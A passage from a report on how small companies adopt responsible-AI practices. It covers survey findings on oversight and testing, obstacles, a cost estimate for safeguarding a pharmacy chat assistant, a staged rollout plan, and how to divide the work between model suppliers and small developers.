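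Many respondents seemed to overestimate their oversight. About 58% gave their organisation at least 8 out of 10 for human control of AI, but only 37% had any way to intervene, and only 23% had specific measures for systems that learn or act on their own.

Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports on nearly 250 organisations that later assessed themselves online. Just over half had involved their leaders in responsible AI, but only 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences and similar problems in live systems. These organisations chose to take part, and Fifth Quadrant sells help with responsible AI. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports on a monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium-sized Australian businesses. About half of those using AI checked its outputs before they affected customers, and far fewer had a formal complaint process.

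Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product management and interviewed 25 product managers. About 80% of survey respondents had adopted at least one responsible practice, most often protecting private data (46.9%). Only 14.2% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The survey wasn't limited to small companies. Some respondents may only have used AI in their daily work, so the share of developers who test this way could be higher.

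Pan and colleagues studied developers directly, although their sample isn't representative. Fifteen of the 20 teams they interviewed had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions in live use. In the accompanying survey, 74% of those who answered the question had people check outputs, and 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many of these developers seem to have started with human review and tight limits, leaving systematic testing for later.

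### Why the work doesn't get done

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development. Most of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better at describing the obstacles than at measuring how much each one matters. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

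Often nobody is responsible for the task. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that he trusted his coworkers to have approved a tool already. Engineers may expect the product manager to decide, while the product manager expects someone more senior to do it. This happens mostly in larger organisations. In a company of eight, everyone may know that nobody has tested the filter but still put off the test until someone has time. Putting one person's name beside each rule takes almost no effort.

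Pressure to release is strong because shipping brings rewards sooner than testing does. A new feature may win a customer this month, whereas a test is useful only for preventing a failure, which nobody then sees. One interviewee said that promotions were closely tied to shipping products. In a startup, the company's survival may depend on a release. Deng and colleagues report that people in small firms recognise the value of checks but have little time for them. If the company has six months of money left and a pharmacy will sign only if the assistant goes live on Monday, the founders will find it hard to wait a week for tests. Agreeing on release conditions in advance also helps with this pressure.

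Documents fall behind because updating them is a separate job from changing the product. Suppose an engineer changes a prompt in ten minutes and needs another twenty to update three documents. With a release every week, someone will soon skip an update. Once employees find errors in a document, they stop relying on it and have even less reason to keep it current. The company can avoid this by generating the release record automatically.

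Record-keeping can also become a formality. If a client only checks that a risk form exists, the quickest way to complete it is to copy last quarter's answers. The company can test its records by picking an old complaint every three months and using them to try to trace the cause. It can drop any form that nobody uses to trace complaints or make decisions, unless a law or contract requires it.

Startups also depend unusually heavily on other organisations. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American companies to examine how startups comply with outside pressure or resist it. That pressure can help safety. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which teams gained support for making AI systems easier to explain once customers asked for it. Smith and colleagues describe research on German startups where ethical practices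 succeeded because people treated them as both an individual and a shared responsibility, and made decisions as a group. A team of eight could make such decisions together in its weekly meeting.

A written policy may also help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the product management survey, the odds of adversarial testing were 14 times as high in organisations with a generative AI policy. That overstates the difference in probability. If 3% of people without a policy did such tests, 14 times the odds would mean about 30% of people with one did, or ten times as many. Companies may also adopt policies and testing as part of the same programme, in which case the policy doesn't cause the testing.

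### What the first year might cost

This estimate assumes that the assistant handles 10,000 messages a day for 40 pharmacies throughout the year. It counts only the company's own staff hours, not the time pharmacy employees spend approving refunds and answering medicine questions, which they would do without the assistant too. All the times are assumptions.

| Practice | Setting up | Running for a year | Total hours |
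|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Ten rules at 4 hours each; a one-hour meeting of all eight employees; 16 hours on contracts and the usage policy | 2 hours a month checking the rules and the supplier's policy | 88 |
| Output filtering | 80 hours of building; 600 labelled examples at 2 minutes each | 2 hours a week studying the filter's mistakes | 204 |
| Human review | 80 hours building the queue, approval screen and payment limits | 1 hour a day on flagged replies; 5 hours a month measuring how well reviewers do | 505 |
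| Recording changes | 60 hours automating records, logs and tests; 500 test cases at 6 minutes each | 1 hour for each of 50 releases; 16 hours for each of four base-model tests; 1 hour a month practising rollback | 236 |
| All four | 354 hours | 679 hours | 1,033 |

If an employee works 1,600 hours a year and costs €50 an hour, this comes to about two thirds of a full-time job, or €52,000. That is about 5% of a €1 million annual turnover.

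The total depends mostly on the time spent on flagged replies, estimated at an hour a day for a filter with a false positive rate of 0.2%. At 2%, the flags would take seven hours a day, and the total would rise to about 3,200 hours, or €160,000. Doubling the time for all the building work would add only €11,000. A developer who needs to save money should therefore start by reducing false alarms. The company could also send all the flags to the pharmacies, which would cut its own cost to about €33,000 but leave the pharmacies with the work.

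Computing costs much less. Filtering every message and reply would cost about $660 a year at $0.09 per 1,000 checks, the price Waibl and colleagues gave for Qwen3Guard 8B. Having a policy-reading model check 600 replies a day would add about $20. Release tests, four comparisons of base models, and 50 test messages every morning would require about 59,000 replies from the base model, which would add $590 at an assumed one cent each. The total would be less than $1,300 a year.

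Figures for legal compliance cover different work, so they allow only a rough comparison. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), 47% of 15 respondents spent less than ten hours a month mapping and validating legal obligations. That is under 120 hours a year, but it excludes building filters and reviewing replies. The impact assessments that ACT cites estimate that compliance for one high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros, several times the estimate for the pharmacy assistant. At the invented prices used earlier, an outside audit would cost €7,200 in the first year, about a seventh of the cost of the four practices.

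*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that small firms and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the EU AI Act. It describes compliance checkers, which help developers work out what the Act requires, as an economical response. A checker may save a lawyer's time, but the company still has to test its dose filter.

### Before the first user

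The company should first list the permitted uses and write the rules against the worst harms, because its filters, tests and reviewers will all check against them. It should then limit the assistant's tools. At launch, the assistant could look up orders but not propose refunds. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues let its agent write bug reports but not change the live system.

Logs and the release record come next, because the company can add a better filter later but can't recreate logs it didn't keep.

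The first customer might ask about a dose or hint at suicide, so the dose check, the prepared reply and a pharmacist to take over must also be ready at launch. A few simple rules and a ready-made model that reads the company's policy are enough for the first filter. The company can adjust the thresholds once it has real traffic to measure.

In the estimate above, the rules and contracts take 64 hours and the automatic records and tests take 60. Adding 20 hours for 200 test cases and 24 for a simple filter gives 168 hours, or about four weeks for one employee. Founders may reasonably object that this is a lot of work for a product nobody may want. They can reduce it by launching with order tracking alone, though customers will still type questions about medicines.

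The first users should be people who can recognise mistakes. People interviewed by Pan and colleagues described releasing agents internally first, where errors matter less and supervision is easier. For two weeks, the company's own staff and a client's pharmacist could pose as customers.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre lists risk assessments for each use and procedures for investigating incidents as next steps rather than starting points. The pharmacy company should have a short version of both at launch because its first incident could involve a medicine. A company whose software summarises its clients' internal meetings could probably follow the centre's order. A product for children or people in distress would also need most of the next stage's work done before launch.

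### Before the first sensitive decision

The next stage begins when the company wants the assistant to propose refunds or flag accounts for suspension. Until then, the assistant does nothing that needs approval, and the company can learn from a few months of logs how many refund requests to expect and at what times of day.

The company should set the payment limits first, because they work even when a reviewer is tired. It then needs the approval screen, an appeal button, and a decision about what happens when nobody answers. Pharmacy staff should approve every refund until the company has measured the assistant's error rate and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the company should improve the screen or tighten the limits before adding reviewers.

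Some products make sensitive decisions from their first day. A company whose product ranks job applicants has to finish both stages before launch, and the law may require much more.

### Before the first large customer

Suppose a chain of 80 pharmacies wants to use the assistant, which would triple its traffic. A faulty release would affect three times as many people. A founder could phone three small clients after a mistake, but that wouldn't work with a chain.

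The company should now expand its tests from the 200 cases written before launch to the full 500, release changes in stages, practise rolling them back and prepare a second release on another supplier's model. It should also write a page about the assistant's limits and test results. There is good reason not to do all of this earlier, because income from the contract can help pay for it.

If the chain asks for a certificate, the company should first offer its test results instead. It should start on certification only if the chain won't sign without it, because preparing the documents could take months and wouldn't improve the filter.

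If a supplier announced that it would retire the base model, the regression tests and the second model would become urgent, even for a company with only three clients. If a company planned to enter a high-risk field, the legal work would come earlier in the order, because the company may need to change its design to comply.

### Who should carry the load?

Suppliers of base models have more staff than small developers and control the models. A supplier can also fix a fault once for every developer who uses its model. If 5,000 small developers each spent 20 hours testing whether the same model recognises hints of self-harm, they would spend 100,000 hours on largely the same work.

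Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, add that developers who modify someone else's model may lack the access or information they need to find the risks they have created. Regulation can also be a greater burden on small companies. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees complained that he couldn't tell what values had gone into a model's safety measures. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes safety tests for finished applications, but warns that these could "inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier model developers". It presents them as an addition to the suppliers' own tests.

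The small developer, however, knows how people use the product. No supplier could know that pharmacy 12 allows returns for 30 days, or test whether its night pharmacist answers. Williams and colleagues agree that suppliers are unlikely to predict or prevent every risk that later modifications create. They also warn that suppliers might become too restrictive if the law made them responsible for those risks. A cautious supplier might, for example, forbid all pharmacy products, even those that only track parcels.

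Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both suppliers and other developers. They would also require suppliers to reduce the risks from later modifications, and would add targeted duties for other developers only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their proposal covers companies that modify a model, including by fine-tuning it or building software around it, but not those that use a model as it is. The pharmacy company is close to the boundary between the two. Much of what concerns Williams and colleagues is also severe misuse, such as help with weapons, where the supplier's control of the model matters more than a company's knowledge of its returns policies.

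It would be reasonable to give each task to whoever can do it most easily with the information they have. Suppliers would test for hazards that most products share, publish the results for every version, and give plenty of notice before changing or retiring a version. The small developer would write the rules for its own product, limit the product's tools and test the whole system, while each pharmacy would staff its own queue.

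This division works only if suppliers share their results. If a supplier published how often each version gives medical advice despite instructions not to, the company could shorten its 16-hour test of a new base model. Until then it has to run the full test, because such a small customer has little power to demand anything from its supplier. Small developers would have more influence as a group. Ten companies that sell to pharmacies could share one set of test questions about medicines and jointly ask suppliers to publish each new version's results on it.
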